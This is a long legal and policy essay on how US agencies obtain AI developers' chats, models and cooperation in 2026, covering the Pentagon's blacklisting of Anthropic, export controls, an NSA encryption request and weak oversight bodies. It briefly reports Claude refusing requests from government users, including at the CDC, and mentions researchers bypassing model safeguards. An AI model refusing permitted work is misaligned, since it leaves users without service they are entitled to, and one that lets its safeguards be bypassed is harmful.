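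A private search can count as a government search if the searcher is really working for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railroad drug tests as government searches even though federal rules allowed the tests without requiring them, because officials had removed the legal obstacles, made plain that they wanted the testing and claimed a right to the results. Lower courts often ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had its own reasons. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee who had opened a passenger's case counted as a government agent because the Drug Enforcement Administration had paid him for earlier tips and he hoped for another reward.

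Courts have usually found that email companies were not acting for the government when they scanned users' messages, so the scans did not need a warrant. Appeals courts accepted that AOL and Yahoo had business reasons for keeping child abuse images off their services. The companies had to report any images they found, but no law required them to search. The same reasoning should apply to AI developers that scan chats to enforce their own rules.

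The defense that a company searched on its own initiative would be weaker if an FBI agent asked it to watch a particular user, or if a law required the scanning. OpenAI's promise to work out its referral rules with the Canadian government is a matter for Canadian courts, but an American defendant could also use a similar promise to argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf. If a court agreed, it could exclude the evidence from the trial, but that would not help anyone whom the police questioned but never charged.

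The other limit applies to the police, who may need a warrant to search further than a private party already has. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could open it again without a warrant because this revealed little that the employees had not already seen. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), the FBI needed a warrant to screen films that a private company had received by mistake but had not watched.

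Under the private search doctrine, officers can read the chatbot messages that an Anthropic reviewer has read and passed on. They would generally need a warrant to go through the rest of the account, unless an emergency excused them from getting one. Appeals courts disagree about material that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google's system had matched to known abuse material but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed the police to open files matched in that way. A classifier's guess that a conversation is threatening is far less certain than a match with a known image, so the case for letting the police read the conversation without a warrant is weaker. Human review therefore protects the user and also helps keep the prosecution's evidence admissible.

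### What the companies count

The two companies' reports for the second half of 2025, the latest that show both requests and outcomes, give these figures:

| July to December 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for account records | 224 received, 146 granted | 20 received, 7 granted |
| Requests for contents | 75 received, 62 granted | 2 received, 2 granted |
| Emergency requests | 10 received, 1 granted | None |
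| National security demands | 0–249 | Not yet published (0–99 for all of 2024) |
| Reports to police on the company's own initiative | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI agreed to one emergency request in ten, so it evidently refuses some. The number of requests is growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for account records, 146 for contents and 28 in emergencies, according to its *Trust & transparency*, which does not show how many it granted. TechSpot's figure of more than 80 accounts disclosed in late 2025 covers only contents. Requests for records led to disclosures about 307 accounts, some of which may also be in the contents total. A year earlier, OpenAI reported disclosures about 17 accounts for contents and 114 for records.

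The last row of the table matters most. In the Palm Beach, San Francisco and Florida cases, the company initiated the report, so none of them belongs in its count of emergency requests. Neither company publishes how many chats its staff read, how many users they report, which agencies receive the reports or how often the reports are false alarms. O'Leary promised the Canadian government to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2026 include none of these numbers.

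The national security ranges are also hard to use because they start at zero and combine several kinds of demand. Anthropic reports a narrower range than OpenAI but publishes it after a one-year delay, an option under federal law.

The companies disclose more about the reports they have to make. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals, about one in ten of which succeeded. Anthropic bans people for many reasons, so the success rate of appeals doesn't measure its mistakes about violence. Users can appeal a wrongful ban, but if the company wrongly reports them to the police, they have to explain the mistake to the police.

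There is no public evidence so far that AI developers informally hand over users' chats to intelligence agencies in bulk. Each known voluntary report concerned one user and an alleged threat, and went to the police or the FBI. The companies' written policies also rule out giving chats to an agency that merely asks, except in an emergency. Transparency reports would not reveal a bulk arrangement made by personal contact, because they count formal requests. Telegraph companies kept such an arrangement out of public view for thirty years.

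## How voluntary is the cooperation?

A company that can lawfully refuse a request may still be penalized for refusing. Joseph Nacchio claimed that the NSA withheld a contract from Qwest after he turned down a request in 2001, but no court tested the claim. In 2026 the Pentagon announced on social media that it was punishing an AI developer, and the developer sued.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's usage policy for military work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for two years officials did not call these bans a security problem. The Defense Department even gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the fall of 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions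 with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

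Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on March 3. It rested on two laws, one from 2010 that covers the Pentagon's national security systems and a broader one from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Meanwhile, even agencies remote from the dispute, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, dropped Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than the $200 million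 ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, heard the challenges to the designation under the 2010 law and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. She suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. Her reasons are in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

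The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. There was little evidence of any hidden danger. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government dropped its early claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and argued instead that it could not trust the company not to tamper with a future version.

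Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the department's own rules required. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment, which should have come from the department's intelligence under secretary. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft of the contract.

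Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument because nobody had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it.

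No law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, as the government conceded. Its lawyers asked Lin to treat that part of his post as having no legal effect. She refused, because the department could enforce it by "quietly declining" to sign future contracts with companies that disobeyed. An unlawful demand from a large customer can therefore work without a formal penalty.

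The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. The department continued removing the company's products and expected to finish by September 30, according to a government lawyer cited in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

Part of Lin's reasoning helps only companies that refuse in public, and most refusals of informal access are private. A developer that privately turned down an agency and then lost its contracts could still argue that the government had misused the 2010 law, but it would have no public speech for the First Amendment to protect.

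### The September ruling against it

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

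On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarizes the majority's reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk, because Anthropic's built-in limits on Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company favored regulating AI.

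The two courts read much the same dispute differently. Lin had considered one case, from 2025, in which Claude refused users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The courts applied different laws, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the judges also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's account of its motives.

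The September ruling matters more for other developers, because it lets the military treat a refused contract term as a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), arguing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March order to a different court, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

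Congress could settle part of the question. By July, a defense bill for the following year included language against designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a report from Lin's courtroom.

### The June export controls

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

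Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Fable and Mythos and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for something it could previously export freely. Officials have often sent such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the method familiar but the breadth unprecedented, and noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. That suspicion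 is hard to dispel when the letter is private, because nobody can compare Anthropic's treatment with its competitors'.

The legal basis was weak in two respects:

- Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his order covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.
- Export law covers the "release" of technology, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. Commerce had published three opinions saying that remote use of software was not an export.

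Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that customers can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to many questions. It finds this unpersuasive because the rules don't treat the mere possibility of access as a release. Congress was also considering a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

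Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a court to decide. The known legal challenge came from a customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada. Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the end of the controls to June 30.

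The quoted part of the letter contains a promise by Anthropic to cooperate in future, including on releases. It mentions no change to either model, although people often say that Anthropic got its models back by agreeing to changes. No statute required the promise, but Anthropic made it while its best products were off the market. Any later access the company gives under that commitment would count as voluntary.

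In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had invited Anthropic to pause or fix the models voluntarily before issuing its order. If it had, the order was a consequence of Anthropic declining or taking too long. Otherwise, Anthropic had no chance to cooperate before the government compelled it.

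### OpenAI's limited preview

On June 26, the day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. The company had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names the government knew. Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming the company, mentions no legal authority for the request. The June executive order did not require developers to delay a release.

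OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability" in the following weeks. General release came on July 9, after a 13-day delay. Unlike the telegraph companies, OpenAI told the public that the government had asked for the limit.

Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI, and they had little need to, because two weeks earlier they had shown that they could take a competitor's models off the market overnight. OpenAI's phrase suggests that it expected a slower release if it declined. But OpenAI may also have wanted a cautious launch for a model that is good at hacking. Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview in April, before the government issued any order. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

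### The encryption request

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that private talks about encryption had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was advancing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

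The administration then asked the companies to pause that work. It is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research. VandeHei names no law behind the request, no official who made it and no penalty for refusing.

The article's headline attributes the effort to the NSA, but its text says that "the Trump administration" made the request. Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down. The article's account and the denial could both be true if the White House or another agency made the request. The article also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". It doesn't name them, so they may include the two that Commerce restricted in June. If there were others, officials were exercising a power over releases that no published law gives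 them.

VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but also called the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". The companies had good reason to cooperate, since a working attack on common encryption would endanger their own systems and customers. They raised the problem themselves and welcomed the public warning and guidelines the NSA later issued. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

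The government has asked for restraint in this field before. In 1981, a study group formed at the NSA's urging recommended that academics voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. As in 2026, officials had no general power to stop the work. But a professor could decline with few consequences, whereas the companies that received the 2026 request needed the government's goodwill over contracts, export rules and the review of their next models.

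### Persuasion and coercion

American courts have mostly drawn the line between persuasion and coercion in cases about speech. Officials may criticize a company, argue with it and ask it to change its behavior, but they may not threaten government punishment to suppress speech they could not ban directly.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation, reminded them it could recommend prosecution and sent the lists to the police. An officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and the distributor stopped selling the books. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, and it argued that it was only giving advice. The Supreme Court looked at the practical effect and found a system of informal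 censorship.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional, so an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. To decide whether an official has coerced someone, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

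*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to prove in court that government pressure caused a company to act. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure, so they could not trace particular removals to the government. The three dissenters thought that one user had shown enough to sue and that the pressure on Facebook was coercive.

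Hegseth's ultimatum is the easiest of the 2026 episodes to classify, because he named a deadline and a penalty that he had the power to impose. Lin cited *Vullo* for a narrower point, that officials cannot escape the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships instead of its words. She distinguished the government's choices as a buyer, which get more deference from courts, from its use of public power. Refusing to buy Claude was a buyer's choice, but ordering every military contractor to shun its maker was not. The D.C. Circuit saw an ordinary contract dispute, so it did not think speech was the reason for the exclusion.

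The June letter to Anthropic was a command, so the main question is whether Commerce had the authority to issue it. The commitment Anthropic made before the controls ended resembles *Vullo* more closely, because an official with power over a company eased a penalty after the company promised something. But companies may also settle with regulators, and such promises are common. Much would depend on whether the promise addressed the danger that prompted the order or gave the government something unrelated.

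OpenAI's delay is a harder case. Under *Vullo*, the question is whether OpenAI could reasonably have understood the request as a threat, and the treatment of Anthropic would be part of the context. A customer who sued over the delay would have an advantage over the users in *Murthy*, because OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for it. They would still have to show that OpenAI would have released the model sooner without the request.

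On the known facts, the encryption request was persuasion, because the companies brought the problem to the government and nobody has described a threat. Evidence that officials had privately blocked models would weaken that conclusion. Asking researchers to stop work or withhold results is also closer to restricting speech than asking to test a model is.

All three precedents have limited reach here because they protect speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Showing an unreleased model to the NSA does not suppress speech, so a company pressured into doing that might have no claim under *Bantam Books*. It would have to argue that the official lacked authority or broke the rules for agency decisions, and there would usually be no written decision to challenge. Companies also rarely sue officials whose approval they expect to need soon. Anthropic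 sued over the Pentagon's measures, which threatened billions of dollars in revenue, but it negotiated over the export order.

### The case for the government

Officials sometimes have to act before they can prove a danger or pass a law. If a customer could turn Fable 5 into a tool for breaking into computers, every day it stayed on sale gave attackers more time. A discovery that could undermine encryption is similarly urgent. A private request is often the least harmful response because it can come within hours, doesn't tell adversaries what to look for, and is easier to reverse than a statute.

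The Pentagon also had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's terms. According to Michael, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. No army would want to depend on a supplier's answer during an operation. Any large buyer sets terms and drops suppliers that refuse them, but an ordinary buyer can't invoke a security law against a supplier or order other companies to avoid it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the department was free to choose its vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one.

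Companies also benefit from cooperating. The largest developers got a say in the government's review framework. Early access gives officials confidence in a model, which may prevent a surprise like the one in June. Voluntary arrangements can also persuade Congress that it doesn't need stricter law, and a developer that helps write informal rules may find them easier to live with than a licensing statute. In this respect the companies are bargaining, and they willingly accept some of the terms that look imposed on them. Those terms are harder to justify to users and smaller competitors, who have no part in the negotiation.

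### When the agency needs the company

Agencies that depend on a model lose some of their power over its developer. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat but gave it up to six months to keep serving the department, because the military could not replace Claude immediately. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that period. By April the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the designation.

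Anthropic's bargaining power came from having a model that others could not match. It was stronger in April, when officials badly wanted Mythos, than in February, when Hegseth could say that other vendors had never raised such concerns and OpenAI was ready to step in. Google and OpenAI have been close behind in most areas, so a lead of this kind may last only months.

A developer's leverage also comes mostly from its next model, because an agency with a copy of the current one on its own network can keep running it. Withholding a newer version hurts the agency only if it needs that version, and the more it needs it, the more tempted it will be to compel the developer to supply it. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act at the same meeting where he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He never used the Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government can use it to force an AI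 developer to supply a model without its restrictions.

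## Who can check these arrangements?

A developer that disagrees with an agency can take the dispute to court, as Anthropic did, but when the two agree, someone else has to notice the arrangement. Courts, Congress, inspectors general, a civil liberties board, journalists and the companies' own directors can look into government access. Most of them start from a complaint or a document, and an informal arrangement may not produce either.

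### Courts need someone who can prove an injury

After the Church Committee exposed the telegram program, 27 people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the NSA, other agencies and three telegraph companies. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the NSA had acquired their messages. The NSA had put about 1,200 Americans on its watch lists and sent other agencies about 2,000 reports based on what it found.

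The defense secretary invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. The trial judge thought the government could at least say whether it had taken the plaintiffs' telegrams, because so much about the telegrams was already public. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). The appeals judges reasoned that a foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare the answers and work out which circuits the NSA monitored. They likened intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which harmless facts add up to a revealing picture.

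The trial judge had read classified affidavits and heard the NSA's deputy director in private. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not take part, even if ordered to keep what they learned secret. A D.C. Circuit judge who wanted the full court to rehear the case objected that the panel had never weighed the interest in disclosure against the claim of secrecy.

The case ended in 1982. According to Lexplug's *Adele Halkin v. Richard Helms, Department of State*, a summary for law students, the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a provable injury that entitles someone to sue. Without the privileged evidence, they could not show that the NSA had intercepted their messages, and having their names on a watch list was not enough. No court decided whether the program had been legal, although Congress had published the story seven years earlier.

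Chatbot users who suspected that an intelligence agency had their conversations would face the same obstacle. When an agency tests an unreleased model, the developer may be the only possible plaintiff, because the agency takes nobody's messages. A developer's lawsuit can reveal a lot, as Anthropic's did by putting the Pentagon's internal risk assessment and its negotiator's emails on the public record within six months, but a developer that agreed to the access has no reason to sue.

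### Congress has to know what to ask for

Congressional committees can investigate without anyone filing a lawsuit. They can subpoena companies, hear classified testimony and publish over a president's objections, as the Church Committee did when it named the telegraph companies. Since 1980 the law has also required intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities.

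An agency initially decides for itself what counts as an intelligence activity worth reporting. An NSA analyst's afternoon with a commercial model might not seem to qualify, and there is no list of such contacts for a congressional committee to request. If the work is classified, committee members who learn of it can rarely discuss it with colleagues outside the committee, let alone with voters.

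Members also get much of their information in conversation. A written test report would have settled the dispute over what the NSA's director told Senator Mark Warner about Mythos, at least for anyone cleared to read it. Members outside the intelligence committees mostly write letters.

### Inspectors general need a trail

An inspector general is an internal investigator who reports to both the head of an agency and Congress. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed the exigent letters because Congress had ordered a related review. The March 2006 law that renewed the Patriot Act required the office to review the FBI's national security letters, and investigators came across the exigent letters while doing so.

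The Justice Department inspector general's investigators could read FBI emails, question FBI staff and compare the dates on letters with the dates on records. The FBI's most informal requests were the hardest for them to check. A letter had a signature and a phone number they could trace, but they could find a request made on a sticky note only if a phone company employee had logged it. The inspector general can also subpoena documents from a company but can't compel its employees to testify.

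An agency's access to an AI model would leave a trail of account records, logs and test plans. An inspector general could examine these if the model ran on a government network. If it ran on the developer's servers, most of the records would belong to the developer.

Inspectors general also have less job security than before. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed new leaders for several oversight bodies, some of which the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened (Newhouse 2026, *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*). No inspector general has announced an inquiry into the 2026 model review or the NSA's use of Mythos.

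### A civil liberties board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board seems the most natural body to check these arrangements. Its members can read classified files, and its reports have revealed violations under section 702. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had one member since early 2025, when Trump removed its three Democrats and left a Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their firing illegal, writing that it would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). That summer the D.C. Circuit (2025) put his order on hold while the government appealed.

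The board's prospects worsened in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarizes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The dispute over the board was still in court on November 13, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to protect the board. After *Slaughter*, the two members would have to persuade the court that their board differs from the agencies the ruling covers.

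The staff still publish reports, including one in April 2026 that praised section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched too rarely for Americans' information. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024. Even under those rules, the board needs a majority vote to ask the attorney general to subpoena a company.

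Even a full board might lack authority over most AI arrangements, because Congress assigned it to review the government's actions against terrorism. That would include collecting a terrorism suspect's chats, but probably not testing how well a model can break into computers.

### What a records request can find

A FOIA requester doesn't have to show an injury. But the NSA can often refuse to say whether it has any records, as the privacy group EPIC found when it asked about Google.

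EPIC sent its request on February 4, 2010, the day newspapers reported that Google had gone to the NSA after the Chinese break-in. It asked for any cybersecurity agreement between Google and the NSA and for their communications about Gmail's encryption. In March the NSA refused to confirm or deny that such records existed, which is known as a Glomar response. EPIC sued in September, lost in 2011, and then appealed, according to the timeline in its *FOIA Cases*.

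In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit ruled entirely for the agency. Under a 1959 law, the NSA cannot be required to disclose information about its activities. The court held that these activities include any relationship or communication with a private company, whoever made the first contact, so even an unsolicited letter from Google was protected. The NSA did not have to prove that disclosure would do harm, or even search its files. Newspaper reports and a former NSA director's remark that such collaboration was inevitable did not oblige the agency to answer, because only the agency can waive secrecy.

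One of the court's reasons was that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if a records request could expose them. Britt Snider had predicted a similar effect when the Church Committee voted to name the telegraph companies, but he later admitted that cooperation had continued. The court did not need evidence of this effect because the 1959 law was broad enough to decide the case.

A journalist who asked the NSA for its correspondence with OpenAI about an unreleased model could expect the same answer. Executive Order 14409 publicly confirms that the review exists, but the court required an official disclosure that matched the specific information requested. The NSA can still choose to release records, as it did with the emails between its director and Google's chairman.

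The 1959 law was written for the NSA, so a FOIA request to CAISI is more likely to succeed, although companies can ask the center to withhold their trade secrets. Records may become harder to get if the center's work moves to the White House, because FOIA doesn't cover the president's immediate staff or offices whose only function is to advise the president.

Contracts are easier to request because they have names, dates and signatures. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's agreements with the four AI developers, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It published its findings about fourteen months after the companies signed. The documents, more than 400 pages in all, revealed briefings, exercises and embedded engineers that the official announcements had left out.

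The redactions cover the information an outsider would most need to judge the deals. As the agreements grew, the Pentagon added items to the list of what it was buying, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire oversight section of OpenAI's contract. The government says the two documents about reducing refusals, which are among the most informative in the set, were released by mistake.

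### Checks inside the companies

Companies' transparency reports count formal demands for users' data. They would not include an agency's access to a model, an engineer's advice to a military unit or a tip from a company's security team, so an accurate report could omit all the informal help a developer gave the government that year.

A board of directors could ask about all of these arrangements, but it depends on managers to raise them, and managers may not know about them. No telegraph company witness could remember senior executives ever reviewing the handover of messages. Where the work is classified, a director without a clearance may get only a vague description. The independent board committees planned under the White House accord are supposed to review controls on the companies' own models, but nothing published requires them to review what the companies give security agencies.

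Shareholders have had some success. After Snowden's disclosures, investors in AT&T and Verizon filed proposals asking for reports on government requests, and in December 2013 both companies announced that they would publish them. Shareholders got the numbers on formal demands because the companies already kept them, but they would have more trouble getting a count of phone calls between engineers and officials. Investors in a privately held AI developer also lack the public filings and votes that helped the phone companies' shareholders press for disclosure.

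### Whistleblowers and the press

Employees sometimes see things that no outsider can. Mark Klein, the retired AT&T technician, had internal documents to support what he told the Electronic Frontier Foundation about the room in San Francisco. An employee who learns that a colleague has opened an account for the NSA may have only the account name as evidence.

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. On May 15, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill with sponsors from both parties that would change this. The Senate sent it to its health and labor committee, and Congress had not passed it by December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

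The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law. Grassley argues that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from speaking, and 22 groups wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, also backs the bill but wants Congress to strengthen it.

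For now, AI developers' staff who report concerns rely for protection on laws written for other industries and on state laws. California passed one in 2025 that protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks.

Even the federal bill might not protect someone who reports an informal access arrangement. As introduced, it covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an AI system, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Lending a model to the NSA may involve none of these. An engineer with a clearance can lawfully take a concern to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but would risk prosecution by giving classified details to a reporter.

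Reporters have been the quickest check on the AI arrangements. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, revealed the NSA's use of Mythos within weeks of the model's introduction and described the review framework within days of the August briefing. But journalists can't subpoena logs or compare officials' sworn testimony, so later accounts still disagree about why some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 and whether the agency was using Mythos to attack foreign networks.

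### Four arrangements compared

The table shows how each check performed on two older arrangements and two current ones.

| Check | Telegrams, 1945–1975 | FBI unit's exigent letters, 2003–2006 | Model review, 2026 | NSA's use of Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Suit failed in 1982 with no ruling on legality | Surveillance court received false statements without knowing it | No known case | No known case about the use itself |
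| Congress | Exposed it after 30 years | Ordered the review that found the letters, after three years | Has published no findings | One senator spoke publicly after a briefing |
| Inspectors general | No statutory office at the Justice or Defense departments | Exposed them after about four years | No announced inquiry | No announced inquiry |
| Civil liberties board | Did not exist | No known part | No quorum; probably outside its remit | No quorum; probably outside its remit |
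| FOIA | In force from 1967; revealed nothing | Revealed nothing before the inspector general did | Framework still unpublished | NSA may refuse to confirm it has records |
| Transparency reports | Did not exist | Did not exist | Don't cover access to models | Don't cover access to models |
| Boards and shareholders | No witness recalled a senior review | One company tightened its rules after the inquiry began | No public sign of a review | No public sign of a review |
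| Whistleblowers | None came forward | None exposed the letters | People briefed on it described the terms | Unnamed sources told reporters |
| Press | Reported it after Senate staff found a lead | Reported them after the inspector general did | Outlined the terms within days | Revealed it within weeks |

Congress and the inspector general succeeded in checking the older arrangements because they could demand files and question people. Neither has published anything on the newer ones yet. It is still early, as the exigent letters ran for more than three years before anyone outside the FBI and the phone companies examined them. But news reports have let investigators start much earlier than they could with the telegrams.

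### Who holds the unlocked copy?

An investigator who knew about an AI arrangement would still face problems that the telegrams and phone records did not raise.

An agency's use of a reduced-safeguard model is harder to check than its handling of phone records. The FBI could delete the phone records it should not have had, and the inspector general could count how many it deleted. An agency with a copy of a model can run it for purposes nobody has approved, without asking the company for anything more. On a classified network, the agency also controls the record of that use.

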